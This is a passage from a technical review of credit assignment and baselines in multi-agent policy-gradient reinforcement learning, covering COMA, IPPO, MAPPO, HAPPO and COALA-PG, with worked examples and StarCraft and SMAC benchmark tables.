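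The proof also resolves the self-consistency problem. At each update, COMA computes the baseline from the current policy and treats it as a constant when differentiating, even though it depends on π_i. If COMA differentiated the baseline too, the agent would learn nothing, because the average of A_i over the agent's own policy is zero for every policy and therefore has zero gradient.

The proof does not cover the first term, where COMA uses the critic's estimate in place of the return. Critic errors in the baseline are harmless on average, but errors in this term can bias the gradient. Suppose the critic in the three-agent game wrongly assigns 0.7 to the joint action (1, 1, 1) and 0.8 to (0, 1, 1), and correctly assigns 0 to the rest. When both teammates choose 1, agent 1's baseline is 0.75 and its advantages are −0.05 for choosing 1 and +0.05 for choosing 0. The gradient estimate is −0.1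 either way, so the expected gradient over all plays is −0.025 instead of 0.25, and agent 1 learns the wrong choice. If the algorithm subtracted the same faulty baseline from the reward the team received, the expected gradient would still be 0.25.

Castellini and colleagues argue that the critic is likely to make errors because it has to value actions that the agents seldom take. If a policy chooses an action once in a hundred plays, the critic gets little data about it, yet that action's value enters every comparison with the others. They instead learn the immediate reward function, which is an ordinary regression problem with a fixed target, and apply the aristocrat utility to each step's reward. Each agent then sums the resulting differences over the rest of the episode.

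That summation has a flaw that Castellini and colleagues overlook in their proof of unbiasedness. They treat the subtracted sum as a baseline, but it includes later states, which depend on the agent's current action. At every later step, the difference averages zero over the agent's own choice, whichever state the team is in. The later terms therefore contribute nothing to the expected update, and the agent learns only from the immediate effect of its action. Suppose an action earns nothing now but leads to a state where the team receives 10 whatever anyone does. The difference in that state is 10 − 10 = 0, so the agent gets no credit for reaching it. COMA avoids the problem because the Q-value of the first action already includes the 10.

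### The three-agent game with a counterfactual baseline

With an exact critic, the baseline for agent 1 depends only on what its teammates did. If both chose 1, the team earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, depending on agent 1's choice, so the baseline is 1/2. If at least one chose 0, the team earns nothing whatever agent 1 does, so the baseline is 0. The score is again +2 if agent 1 chooses 1 and −2 if it chooses 0.

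| Teammates | Agent 1 | Probability | Reward minus baseline | Gradient estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both choose 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both choose 1 | 0 | 1/8 | −1/2 | 1 |
| At least one chooses 0 | 1 | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| At least one chooses 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |

The average is 0.25, which is the true gradient. The mean square is also 0.25, so the variance is 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875. This is half the variance with the value baseline (0.375) and less than half the variance without any baseline (0.4375).

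With the counterfactual baseline, agent 1 learns only from plays in which its choice mattered. When it chooses 1 and a teammate spoils the result, its update is zero, whereas the value baseline gives an update of −0.25, which is in the wrong direction. When agent 1 alone spoils the result, the counterfactual baseline gives a push of 1 towards choosing 1, compared with 0.25 under the value baseline.

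The same holds for the team as a whole. If exactly two agents choose 1, only the third agent's policy changes, and in the right direction. If all three choose 1, all three become more likely to do so again. In the other half of plays, no agent could have changed the outcome alone, and no policy changes. By the measure in Lowe and colleagues' Proposition 1, the counterfactual baseline gives a correct step in half of plays and never gives a wrong one. The value baseline gives a correct step in 5/8 of plays but a wrong one in the other 3/8.

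The counterfactual baseline also stays exact when the teammates improve. A value baseline has to be learned again, but the counterfactual baseline is still 1/2 or 0 because it depends on the teammates' actions, not on the probabilities of those actions. If agent 1 changes its own policy, the formula uses the new probabilities immediately. The baseline stays exact through these changes only because the game has one step. In longer games, the critic that estimates Q can still become outdated when policies change.

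The counterfactual baseline only halves the number of plays that must be averaged, compared with the value baseline, for the standard error of one agent's estimate to equal its gradient. With three agents, the number falls from six to three. With N agents, it falls from 2^N − 2 to 2^(N−1) − 1, so ten agents still need 511 plays. The counterfactual baseline removes the confusion about which agent deserves credit, but it does not make success more frequent.

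All the remaining variance comes from the teammates. Once their actions are fixed, agent 1's estimate is the same whether it chooses 0 or 1, so it varies only with whether both teammates choose 1. Xiao, Lyu and Amato (2021) criticize COMA for this in *Local Advantage Actor-Critic for Robust Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, because it judges each action against one sampled set of teammates' actions instead of averaging over their possible actions. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* gives a more favourable general result, a bound on COMA's extra variance that does not grow with the number of agents.

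### A critic with one output per action

The baseline needs a value for every action agent i could have taken. A network with one output for each joint action would quickly become too large to train as agents are added. With five agents and ten actions each, it would need 100,000 outputs. Calling a smaller network once for every alternative action would work but be slow.

Foerster and colleagues instead use a critic that takes in the state and the actions of everyone except agent i, and has one output for each of agent i's actions. If agent i has ten actions, the critic has ten outputs however many agents there are, and its input grows only in proportion to the size of the team. One pass through the network gives both terms of the advantage, which is the output for the action agent i took minus the average of all the outputs weighted by the agent's current action probabilities.

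In the three-agent game, this critic would take the teammates' two choices as input. If they choose (1, 1), it should output 0 if the agent chooses 0 and 1 if the agent chooses 1. For any other pair, it should output 0 whatever the agent chooses.

All the agents on a team share one critic. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) lists an agent identifier among the critic's inputs, to specify whose action is being valued. The agents can share a critic because they all have the same reward, which Lowe and colleagues did not assume. COMA's formula also assumes a small set of possible actions. For continuous actions, Foerster and colleagues suggest estimating the average from sampled actions, or choosing forms of policy and critic that allow it to be calculated exactly.

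### What the convergence proof requires

Foerster and colleagues also prove that COMA converges under certain conditions. Because the baseline adds nothing to the expected gradient, they need to consider only the Q term. The agents choose independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities, and the individual scores add up to the score of the joint policy:

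```
Σ_i ∇log π_i(a_i|τ_i) Q(s, a) = ∇log π(a|s) Q(s, a)
```

The right-hand side is the ordinary gradient for a single agent that picks the whole joint action. Foerster and colleagues can therefore apply a theorem from Konda and Tsitsiklis's *On Actor-Critic Algorithms* to show that, with probability one, the gradient of the expected return repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero during training. They describe this as convergence to a locally optimal policy, though the gradient can also be zero at points that are not local optima.

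The theorem's conditions are demanding, since policies must be differentiable and the critic must be compatible with them. In Konda and Tsitsiklis's version, the critic is a weighted sum of features, and the features must be able to reproduce the policy's scores. This is because the gradient depends on Q only through its averages against the scores, so the critic can be wrong about everything else as long as it gets those averages right.

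The critic must also learn faster than the policies, by a margin that keeps growing. If β_k is the policy's step size at update k and γ_k the critic's, the ratio β_k/γ_k has to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Steps of 1/k for the policy and 1/k^0.6 for the critic satisfy this condition. After 10,000 updates, the policy's steps are about a fortieth the size of the critic's.

Finally, the critic has to learn from complete returns, which means using TD(λ) with λ = 1. For smaller λ the critic bootstraps, and Konda and Tsitsiklis guarantee only that the gradient comes within some distance of zero. Moving λ closer to 1 can make that distance as small as desired.

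Foerster and colleagues' COMA experiments did not meet these conditions. The critic was a multi-layer neural network, λ was 0.8, and the critic and policies had the same learning rate of 0.0005. The training schedule favoured the critic, which took one gradient step for every time step in a batch of episodes, while the policies took one step per batch. This follows the spirit of the theorem, but the critic's lead in update speed did not grow over training.

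Partial observation also causes difficulty, because in most team problems each agent acts on its own history τ_i, while COMA's critic typically takes in the state. Two teams in the same state may have different histories and so behave differently from then on, but a critic that takes in only the state has to give both the same value. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero et al., 2024) shows that the resulting bias in the gradient can be unbounded, and that COMA's convergence argument is valid only when agents observe everything. This bias comes from the Q that replaces the return, not from the counterfactual baseline.

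Changing policies also weaken the case for COMA, because its guarantee requires policies to change slowly compared with the critic. Defenders of plain value baselines rely on the same condition.

### The StarCraft experiment

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each unit and the game's built-in program controlling an equal enemy force. They made the task harder than earlier researchers had by removing the command that walks a unit up to an enemy and then attacks, and by letting each agent observe only what lay within firing range, so that it could not tell a dead enemy from one out of range. In battles between teams of five marines, the win rate of a simple scripted rule, in which the units advance and concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time, fell from 98 per cent with a full view to 66 per cent with the restricted one.

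At each step, all the agents received the same reward, equal to the damage they inflicted minus half the damage they took, with bonuses for kills and for winning. The maps were 3m (three marines), 5m (five marines), 5w (five wraiths, which are flying units) and 2d_3z (two dragoons and three zealots). Each method had 35 independent training runs per map. The table gives mean percentages of battles won at the end of training, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

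| Map | Scripted rule | Decentralised V | Decentralised Q | Central V | Central Q, baseline V | COMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3m | 35 | 47 ± 3 | 56 ± 6 | 83 ± 3 | 83 ± 5 | 87 ± 3 |
| 5m | 66 | 63 ± 2 | 58 ± 3 | 67 ± 5 | 71 ± 9 | 81 ± 5 |
| 5w | 70 | 18 ± 5 | 57 ± 5 | 65 ± 3 | 76 ± 1 | 82 ± 3 |
| 2d_3z | 63 | 27 ± 9 | 19 ± 21 | 36 ± 6 | 39 ± 5 | 47 ± 5 |

The last two columns provide the cleanest test of the baseline. Both methods learn a centralised Q and use it in place of the return, but one subtracts a separately learned V(s) and the other subtracts the counterfactual average. COMA leads by 4, 10, 6 and 8 percentage points. Taking both intervals into account, the lead is clear on 5w and 2d_3z, borderline on 5m and within the noise on 3m. Foerster and colleagues conclude that the counterfactual baseline is crucial when a central Q trains decentralised policies, but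 the results support a consistent but fairly small advantage.

Some of that advantage may arise because COMA calculates both terms of its advantage function from one network. If the critic overrates all of an agent's actions by the same amount, the error cancels. With separate networks for Q and V, the errors do not cancel, so they add noise. The experiment cannot distinguish this benefit from the benefit of including the teammates' actions in the baseline.

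COMA's lead over the central-V method is larger, at 4, 14, 17 and 11 points, but that method also bootstraps from the next state. Its lower scores could come from the resulting bias, the weaker baseline or both. Foerster and colleagues did not test complete returns with V subtracted, or any method without a baseline. Their results show that a counterfactual baseline can beat a value baseline, but not whether a value baseline is better than none.

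Centralising the critic seems to have mattered more than changing the baseline. Replacing a decentralised Q critic with a central Q critic and a V baseline raised the win rate by 27, 13, 19 and 20 points. This comparison is less controlled, because the decentralised critics shared most of their network with the policies and took fewer learning steps.

Foerster and colleagues also report that COMA trained more stably than the central-V method, which they attribute to the form of the advantage. As an agent becomes nearly certain of an action, the baseline, which averages over its policy, approaches the value of that action, so the advantage goes to zero. In the three-agent game, if agent 1 chooses 1 with probability 0.99 and both teammates choose 1, the baseline is 0.99 and choosing 1 has an advantage of only 0.01. With a value baseline, the same agent's advantage stays large at every play,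 and its teammates' choices determine whether it is positive or negative.

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* compares COMA's best run on each map with published results for centralised controllers, which had a full view of the battle and the easier attack command. On 5m, COMA's best run won 95 per cent of games, against 99 and 100 per cent for two such controllers. On 2d_3z it won 65 per cent, against 61 and 90 per cent. But the best of 35 runs overstates its typical performance. COMA averaged 47 per cent on 2d_3z, well below the scripted rule's 63 per cent.

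Foerster and colleagues also tried critics that split the computation between agents, hoping to handle larger teams. They found that the centralised critic did not limit team size. The harder problem was exploration, because several agents had to try a good combination of actions at the same moment. A better baseline helps with that only after the agents have come close to finding such a combination.

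## The case for keeping value baselines and slowing the agents' changes

COMA's convergence proof requires the critic to learn faster than the policies it trains. Other researchers put that condition into practice by keeping the plain value baseline and limiting how far the policies can move between fits of the critic. To limit that movement, they used PPO, a single-agent algorithm that restricts each policy update.

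### Independent PPO

Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, tested the simplest version, independent PPO (IPPO). The agents learn independently but share the weights of one policy network and one critic network. The critic predicts the whole team's reward from only one agent's recent observations.

In theory, IPPO should perform poorly. Its critic gets no information about the teammates, and because IPPO uses generalised advantage estimation with λ = 0.95, the critic's errors can bias the gradient.

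The test was the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of battles similar to those used for COMA. After 10 million steps, IPPO's median win rates on three hard maps were 80 per cent on corridor, 60 per cent on 6h_vs_8z and 90 per cent on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. On all three it beat QMIX, which learns a value for each agent's actions and combines these values through a network that takes in the global state. An early version of multi-agent PPO, whose critic also takes in the global state, had won 0, 9 and 80 per cent of its battles on the same maps.

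Schroeder de Witt and colleagues then removed parts of the algorithm. Without clipping, which is PPO's way of limiting updates, IPPO did poorly on all six maps they tried, and clipping the policy updates was essential. To test whether clipping helped only by slowing learning, they lowered the learning rate of the unclipped algorithm, but this did not close the gap. They suggest that PPO's objective suppresses the most damaging updates and so reduces some forms of non-stationarity.

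Clipping the critic's updates as well helped on some maps, including corridor, which doesn't fit the staleness explanation well. Value clipping keeps the critic's new predictions close to its old ones, so it should slow the critic's adjustment when teammates change. That should have hurt performance if staleness were the main problem.

### What a clipped update limits

PPO reuses each batch of play for several gradient steps, and compares the new policy with the one that produced the batch. The ratio ρ is the new probability of the sampled action divided by the old one. With A as the estimated advantage, each agent maximises

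```
min( ρ·A , clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )
```

where clip() cuts ρ off at the two limits. If the action went better than expected, A is positive and the objective rises with ρ until ρ reaches 1 + ε. Beyond that it is flat, so this sample no longer pushes the policy. If A is negative, the objective goes flat once ρ falls below 1 − ε. A lower learning rate shrinks every step alike, whereas clipping stops only the pushes that have already changed an action's probability a lot.

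The critic lags behind the policies by about one round of training, which goes as follows:

1. All the agents play a batch of episodes with their current policies.
2. The algorithm computes advantages, using a critic that it fitted to earlier batches.
3. Each agent updates its policy on the batch, with clipping.
4. The algorithm fits the critic to the returns in the same batch.
5. The agents play the next batch with their new policies, and the critic's predictions still describe the old ones.

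In the three-agent game, each agent starts by choosing 1 with probability 0.5, and the critic correctly predicts a value of 0.125. With ε = 0.2, clipping keeps each probability between 0.4 and 0.6 for one round, so the true value stays between 0.064 and 0.216 and the critic is off by at most 0.091. With ε = 0.05, it is off by at most 0.02. If all three agents had jumped to 0.8 in one round, the critic would have been off by 0.387.

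The limit applies again each round, so a probability of 0.6 can grow to 0.72 in the next. Clipping therefore slows the drift but doesn't stop it, and the critic has to adjust to the new policies each time. Wang, Zhang and Gao made the same suggestion about PPO with a single agent, so the benefit may have little to do with teammates.

### Multi-agent PPO and the number of passes over the data

The early multi-agent PPO did worse than IPPO, but a better-configured version did not. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tuned both algorithms and compared them with QMIX on 23 SMAC maps. Their multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) differs from IPPO only in its critic, which uses global information during training. The table gives median win rates and standard deviations over six runs on some of the harder maps.

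| Map | IPPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| corridor | 98.4 ± 3.1 | 100.0 ± 1.2 | 84.4 ± 2.5 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 84.4 ± 33.3 | 88.3 ± 3.7 | 9.4 ± 2.0 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 82.8 ± 19.1 | 84.4 ± 34.0 | 82.8 ± 5.3 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 87.5 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 2.5 | 75.8 ± 3.7 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 69.5 ± 11.8 | 93.8 ± 2.4 | 39.1 ± 9.8 |

The two PPO variants perform similarly on every map except 27m_vs_30m, which has by far the largest team in the table. Some standard deviations are very large, which means a few runs failed outright.

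Yu and colleagues also used the speaker-and-listener task, on which policy-gradient methods had done far worse than MADDPG in the 2017 test by Lowe and colleagues. With equal tuning effort and similar amounts of data, MAPPO did better than MADDPG, and IPPO, whose critic is purely local, did slightly worse than MAPPO. A policy gradient with a value baseline can evidently learn the task, although the comparison does not show which of the many differences from the 2017 versions was responsible for the improvement.

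In short football scenarios, MAPPO scored in 66 to 95 per cent of attempts and QMIX in 3 to 16 per cent. Each agent observes the full state in these scenarios, so IPPO and MAPPO are the same algorithm.

The ablations test the effect of slow change more directly. The first varies the number of epochs, or passes PPO makes over each batch. More passes move the policies further before the next batch. With 15 epochs, MAPPO consistently converged to worse policies on the SMAC maps tested, most clearly on corridor and MMM2, while 5 or 10 worked well. Splitting each batch into four parts, which gives four times as many gradient steps per pass, left MAPPO unable to solve any of the selected maps. Using the whole batch was best on 22 of 23 maps. In single-agent control, tens of epochs and 32 or more parts per batch are common. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had also settled on few passes, using one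 on 12 of the 17 maps for which they list settings and four on the other five.

The second ablation varied the clipping range. Values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 often gave worse final policies. A value of 0.05 slowed learning on several maps but gave consistently high and more stable final performance.

Yu and colleagues hypothesize that non-stationarity explains both patterns, but their experiments don't isolate it. With or without teammates, extra passes over a batch can overfit the policy to it, and splitting the batch into smaller parts gives noisier gradients. The clipping ablation also changed the range for the critic and the policy together, so it can't separate their effects. A cleaner test would freeze the teammates' policies and check whether few epochs and tight clipping still worked best.

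Other results do show that critics are harder to train when their targets move. In a task where agents must spread out over several landmarks, returns range from below −200 to 0 and change a lot as the agents improve. Normalizing the critic's targets with their running mean and standard deviation was critical to good performance in this task.

The critic's input mattered too, and probably explains why the early MAPPO failed on corridor. Yu and colleagues found that concatenating all the agents' observations was ineffective, especially with many agents. SMAC's global state worked better but fell short on hard maps, probably because it omits details such as which agent the critic is evaluating and that agent's available actions. Adding the agent's own observation to the global state fixed this.

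Both papers' results show that teams can perform well with a value baseline, which is enough to reject a general claim that such baselines fail when several agents learn. But neither paper includes PPO without a baseline, so the results don't measure how much the baseline contributes.

### Small steps add up over a large team

Clipping limits each agent's change, but an agent's returns depend on the combined changes of all its teammates. If the three-agent game had N agents and each raised its probability of choosing 1 by the full 20 per cent in one round, the value would grow by a factor of 1.2^N, which is 1.7 for three agents, 6.2 for ten and 137 for 27.

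The effect on PPO's theory is just as direct. The usual guarantee says that a small enough policy change which looks good on the old data will also raise the true return. Its proof assumes that the environment responds to an action in the same way before and after the update. Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, replace that assumption. They split the shift in one agent's transitions into pieces by switching the agents from old to new policies one after another, so that each piece comes from one agent's update. This gives a bound for every agent k:

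```
J(new π_k) − J(old π_k) ≥ 1/(1−γ) · [ Σ_j U_j − 2Nγξα/(1−γ) ]
```

U_j is the improvement from agent j's new policy, as estimated from the old data, and ξ is the largest possible advantage. The quantity α is the total change in all N policies, measured by total variation distance. For a policy with two actions, this distance is the change in either action's probability, so moving from 0.5 to 0.6 is a distance of 0.1. If an agent's ratios stay between 1/(1+ε) and 1+ε, its distance is at most ε, so to keep α below some limit δ, each agent's clipping range should shrink to about δ/N.

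As printed, the bound can't guarantee improvement at ordinary discount factors. Each U_j is at most 2ξ times agent j's policy change, so their sum is at most 2ξα. The penalty is Nγ/(1−γ) times that maximum, or 297 times for three agents and γ = 0.99. Smaller steps shrink the maximum and the penalty in the same proportion, so the right-hand side stays negative. This happens because one inequality in the proof is too loose. It bounds a changed policy's average advantage by ξ alone, while the single-agent proof bounds it by ξ times the size of the policy change. Restoring that factor makes the penalty shrink roughly with the square of the step, so sufficiently small steps can guarantee improvement.

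The advice about team size still holds after this repair, and measurements by Sun and colleagues support it. With ε fixed at 0.1, the summed policy change grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. On maps with 10 and 27 agents, learning stalled early when ε was 0.5 or higher. Sun and colleagues recommend values such as 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03 for these maps, but found that 0.01 was too small for good progress with 5 or 8 agents. The game with N agents gives similar limits on ε. Keeping the value's growth per round within the three-agent factor of 1.7 would require ε of about 0.056 for ten agents and 0.02 for 27.

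Clipping also doesn't strictly limit how far the ratios move. Once a sample's ratio reaches the limit, that sample stops contributing to the gradient, but other samples still change the same network and can push the ratio further. Sun and colleagues measured ratios above 1.2 at ε = 0.1 and as high as 1.6 at ε = 0.3, and the range widened with more epochs. They also tried clipping the product of all the agents' ratios instead of each ratio separately. With 10 and 27 agents, this joint clipping performed better at the same ε, which is consistent with the objection because joint clipping limits the team's total change directly.

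Any such limit on policy changes has to be imposed on the whole team. *Model-Based Decentralized Policy Optimization* (2023) argues that IPPO may not guarantee improvement when agents train entirely separately, because the states each agent visits then shift with other agents' updates, which it doesn't control. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also derive an additive bound in *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems*. It sums the policy changes of all the agents in a group to bound how far the group's updates can shift everyone else's returns.

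### Updating one agent at a time

Small steps can still conflict when agents take them simultaneously. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two agents each pick a number and share a reward equal to the product. They draw their numbers from normal distributions with variance 1 and means of −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.0625. Agent 1 should raise its mean because agent 2's is positive, and agent 2 should lower its mean because agent 1's is negative. The trust region lets each mean move by 1. If both agents take the full step, the means become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls to −0.5625.

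Tiny steps avoid this loss, but they lead both means to zero, where both gradients are zero and the expected reward is 0. If the agents instead take turns, agent 1 moves to 0.75 and the expected reward becomes 0.1875. Because agent 1's mean is now positive, agent 2 moves up to 1.25, and the expected reward reaches 0.9375.

The method of Kuba and colleagues makes these turns systematic. It relies on the advantage decomposition, which holds for any cooperative game and any order of the agents:

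```
A(s, a_1, ..., a_N) = A_1(s, a_1) + A_2(s, a_1, a_2) + ... + A_N(s, a_1, ..., a_N)
```

A_m is the gain in expected reward from agent m's action when the agents before it have fixed their actions and those after it still follow their policies. In the three-agent game, suppose all three choose 1. The expected reward starts at 1/8, then rises to 1/4 after agent 1 chooses, to 1/2 after agent 2 and to 1 after agent 3. The three advantages are therefore 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, which add up to 7/8, the advantage of the joint action. Each agent's credit depends on its place in the order, and only the last agent's credit equals its counterfactual advantage in COMA.

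Because the terms add up, the agents can improve the team's return in sequence. Each agent looks for a policy that makes its own term positive, given what its predecessors have changed. An agent that finds none can keep its old policy and contribute zero, so the sum can't go down. Kuba and colleagues prove that, with the usual penalty for large changes, the return never falls from one round to the next. If the order is random, the policies also approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing alone. The equilibrium need not be the best joint policy. If two agents earn 1 when both choose 0, 2 when both choose 1, and nothing otherwise, both choosing 0 is an equilibrium.

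The proof assumes exact advantages for all states and joint actions. The practical versions, HATRPO (which limits the policy change with a constraint) and HAPPO (which clips), estimate one joint advantage for the team, for example with an ordinary value function and generalised advantage estimation. They then multiply it by the probability ratios of the agents that have already updated:

```
M = (new π_1 / old π_1) × ... × (new π_{m−1} / old π_{m−1}) × estimated advantage
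```

Suppose agent 1's probability of choosing 1 has moved from 0.5 to 0.6. When agent 2 updates, plays in which agent 1 chose 1 get a weight of 1.2, and the others get 0.8. Agent 2's expected gradient is then 0.30, which is correct for a teammate at 0.6, rather than the outdated 0.25. This reweighting removes the staleness that arises within a round while keeping the value baseline.

The critic still lags by a round, and the weights add noise. If 26 predecessors had each changed an action's probability by 20 per cent, the weight, which is the product of their probability ratios, could be anywhere from 0.003 to 114.

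On the SMAC maps that Kuba and colleagues tested, every method reached a 100 per cent win rate, so the abstract's claim of better results on all tasks doesn't hold there. The gains came in Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where each agent controls one part of a simulated robot, such as a leg. HATRPO and HAPPO outperformed IPPO, MAPPO and MADDPG, and their lead grew with the number of agents. But the comparison with IPPO and MAPPO doesn't isolate the effect of the new algorithms, because those two baselines used one shared policy for all body parts while the new methods gave each part its own. Kuba and colleagues show elsewhere in the paper that sharing a policy can greatly reduce performance. In their example, a team earns a reward only when one fixed half of its agents chooses 0 and the other half chooses 1, or the reverse. Four agents with a shared policy succeed at most one time in eight.

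### Making the others' learning part of the problem

All of these methods try to keep teammates nearly constant between critic updates. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) instead let the other agents change freely and give the learning agent enough information to predict the changes. Their setting also differs, because each agent has its own reward and may gain at the others' expense.

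Naive agents update after every episode, while learning-aware agents update only after a long series of episodes. A learning-aware agent's policy takes the history of the whole series as input, and that history contains traces of how the opponent has been learning. If the opponent's learning rule is fixed, its changing parameters are a hidden part of the state. The learning-aware agent then faces an ordinary, stationary problem, and the opponent's learning does not make its value function out of date.

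The details of the gradient come from the way naive agents learn. They play B games in parallel and update from all of them together, so one action in one game affects the later episodes of all B games. The algorithm, COALA-PG, therefore credits an action a_l in game b with

```
(1/B) × [ rewards in the rest of this episode of game b
          + rewards in all later episodes of all B games ]
```

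and sums the resulting terms over the games instead of averaging them. Averaging would make the effect of a single action on the opponent vanish when B is large.

The obvious baseline is the expected value of this quantity, but a network would have trouble learning it. With 16 games, the rewards of the current episode would count for only a sixteenth of their normal size in the critic's target. Meulemans and colleagues instead train an ordinary critic V to predict all the rewards still to come in a single game, through every remaining episode. They then build the baseline from it:

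```
baseline = (1/B) × [ V(history of game b now)
                     + Σ over other games of V(their history at the next episode's start) ]
```

The other games' histories up to that point don't depend on the action in game b, so the baseline adds no bias. The same critic also works against other learning-aware agents, with the ordinary weighting. The experiments used λ = 1, so the critic served only as a baseline. For the prisoner's dilemma, a search over 0.98 and 1 selected this value.

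In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, COALA-PG agents exploited naive learners. When three quarters of their training opponents were naive, they also learned to cooperate with one another. Agents trained with the same network but without the correct treatment of parallel games ended up defecting against each other. In a small two-player game where players clean a shared river and pick apples, COALA-PG agents earned more than the alternatives and shared the cleaning more fairly.

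The approach depends on at least one agent learning where the others can observe it. When Meulemans and colleagues trained only learning-aware agents together, the agents could not escape mutual defection. None of these agents updates its policy during a series of episodes, so the history contains no learning to observe. Between series, their policies still change unpredictably.

### How much coordination the tests require

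If SMAC maps can be won without much coordination, success on them is weak evidence about harder cooperative tasks. *SMACv2* (2022) tested a related concern by training open-loop policies, which receive only the agent's identity and the time step. These policies did well on a range of maps, and MAPPO's solved some completely, so agents could win those maps by memorising a sequence of moves. But open-loop policies did significantly worse overall than policies that also receive observations, and MAPPO's learned nothing on corridor and 2c_vs_64zg. Corridor is also one of the maps where clipping and a small number of epochs mattered most, so the evidence for slow change doesn't rest only on the easy maps.

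Agents can react to what they observe without coordinating. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues think that a battle may let agents replace one difficult simultaneous choice with a sequence of easier ones. IPPO failed when they tested it on a stag hunt, a task in which agents lose reward if they attack a target without enough help. Suppose a successful attack earns a reward of 1, a lone attack earns −2, and the teammate joins half the time. Attacking is then worth −0.5 on average, so the expected gradient pushes the agent away from it. Smaller steps only slow this down, and an exact value baseline doesn't change the expected gradient.

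The card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own, requires more cooperation than most of these battles. In Yu and colleagues' tests, IPPO and MAPPO scored about the same with two players, 24.0 and 23.9 out of 25. With five players, IPPO fell to 20.8 and MAPPO to 23.0. A local critic seems to do worse than a centralized one as the team grows, even under the same limits on policy change.

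Recent applied work provides similar evidence. In *CoRe-MARL* (2026), agents redistribute resources between service centres under unknown dynamics. MAPPO and IPPO both improved over 30,000 episodes, but MAPPO ended with an average return of −5.7 and IPPO with −17.8. In the board game of *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026), MAPPO learned faster than independent learners and kept higher returns. Both results favour a critic with global information, and MAPPO still subtracts a plain value baseline.

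## Whether changing teammates bias the gradient or only add noise

Small policy updates and updating agents in turn keep a critic close to the current policies, but it still lags by about a round. The resulting errors only add noise to the gradient if the critic serves as a baseline, but they bias it if the critic replaces the return, wholly or through bootstrapping. When Lowe and colleagues call value baselines problematic, they do not distinguish these cases.

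### The same stale critic in both jobs

Suppose both teammates in the three-agent game raise their probability of choosing 1 from 0.5 to 0.9, while agent 1 stays at 0.5 and nobody refits the critic. Both teammates now choose 1 in 81 per cent of plays, so the true gradient for agent 1 is 0.81. The value of the game has risen from 1/8 to 0.405, but the critic still predicts 1/8. A decentralised critic of action values is also out of date, because it gives 0.25 for choosing 1, which was correct when the teammates were at 0.5, and 0 for choosing 0.

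| What multiplies the score | Average estimate | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward, no baseline | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Reward minus the stale value, 1/8 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Reward minus the fresh value, 0.405 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Stale action value instead of the reward | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The stale baseline gives about half the benefit of a fresh one, and the resulting estimate is still exact on average. The estimate in the last row has by far the lowest variance, but its average is off by 0.56. For a single play, its mean squared error is 0.38, against 0.62 for the reward minus the stale baseline. From the second play on, the stale baseline gives the lower error, because averaging over plays shrinks the noise but not the bias. Here the biased estimate still has the right sign, so agent 1 learns the right choice, but too slowly.

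A stale baseline can be worse than none. When the squared score is the same for every action, as it is here, a baseline reduces the variance only if it is closer to the best baseline than zero is. If the critic in the example is instead fitted when the teammates are at 0.9, and they then fall back to 0.5, it predicts 0.405 where the right value is 0.125. The variance is then 0.69, against 0.44 without a baseline. Competing agents can lower each other's returns like this at any time. The same problem can occur in improving teams if their rewards are negative. In the landmark task where returns climb from below −200 towards 0, a critic that still predicts −200 when the true value is −50 is worse than no baseline.

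Even when a stale baseline helps, it may help only a little. If better teammates add 10 to both rewards in the earlier choice between 10 and 11, the stale baseline of 10.5 is below both, so every action looks better than average. The gradient estimates are 5.25 and −4.75, which still average 0.25, but their standard deviation is 5. With a fresh baseline it would be zero.

Liu and colleagues study a similar error without teammates. They train one policy in many environments with one shared critic, which predicts an average return that is too low for some environments and too high for others. When they gave the critic, but not the policy, the current environment's index, a simulated walker's mean return on unseen terrain rose from 90.7 to 155.6 or 190.4, depending on the critic's design. Badly centred predictions therefore lower returns substantially in practice, but the baseline may not account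 for the whole gain, because critics in such systems usually bootstrap as well.

### Where GAE lets the error in

Most multi-agent systems use the critic for both jobs at once, through generalised advantage estimation. Schulman and colleagues build the estimate from k-step estimates, each of which takes k rewards from the play and lets the critic supply the rest:

```
A^(k) = −V(s_t) + r_t + γ r_{t+1} + ... + γ^{k−1} r_{t+k−1} + γ^k V(s_{t+k})

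GAE_t = (1−λ) [ A^(1) + λ A^(2) + λ² A^(3) + ... ]
```

The term −V(s_t) appears in every k-step estimate, and the weights add up to one, so it appears in the total exactly once. V(s_{t+k}) appears only in A^(k). Collecting the terms gives

```
GAE_t = −V(s_t)  +  Σ_{l≥0} (γλ)^l r_{t+l}  +  Σ_{k≥1} γ^k λ^{k−1} (1−λ) V(s_{t+k})
```

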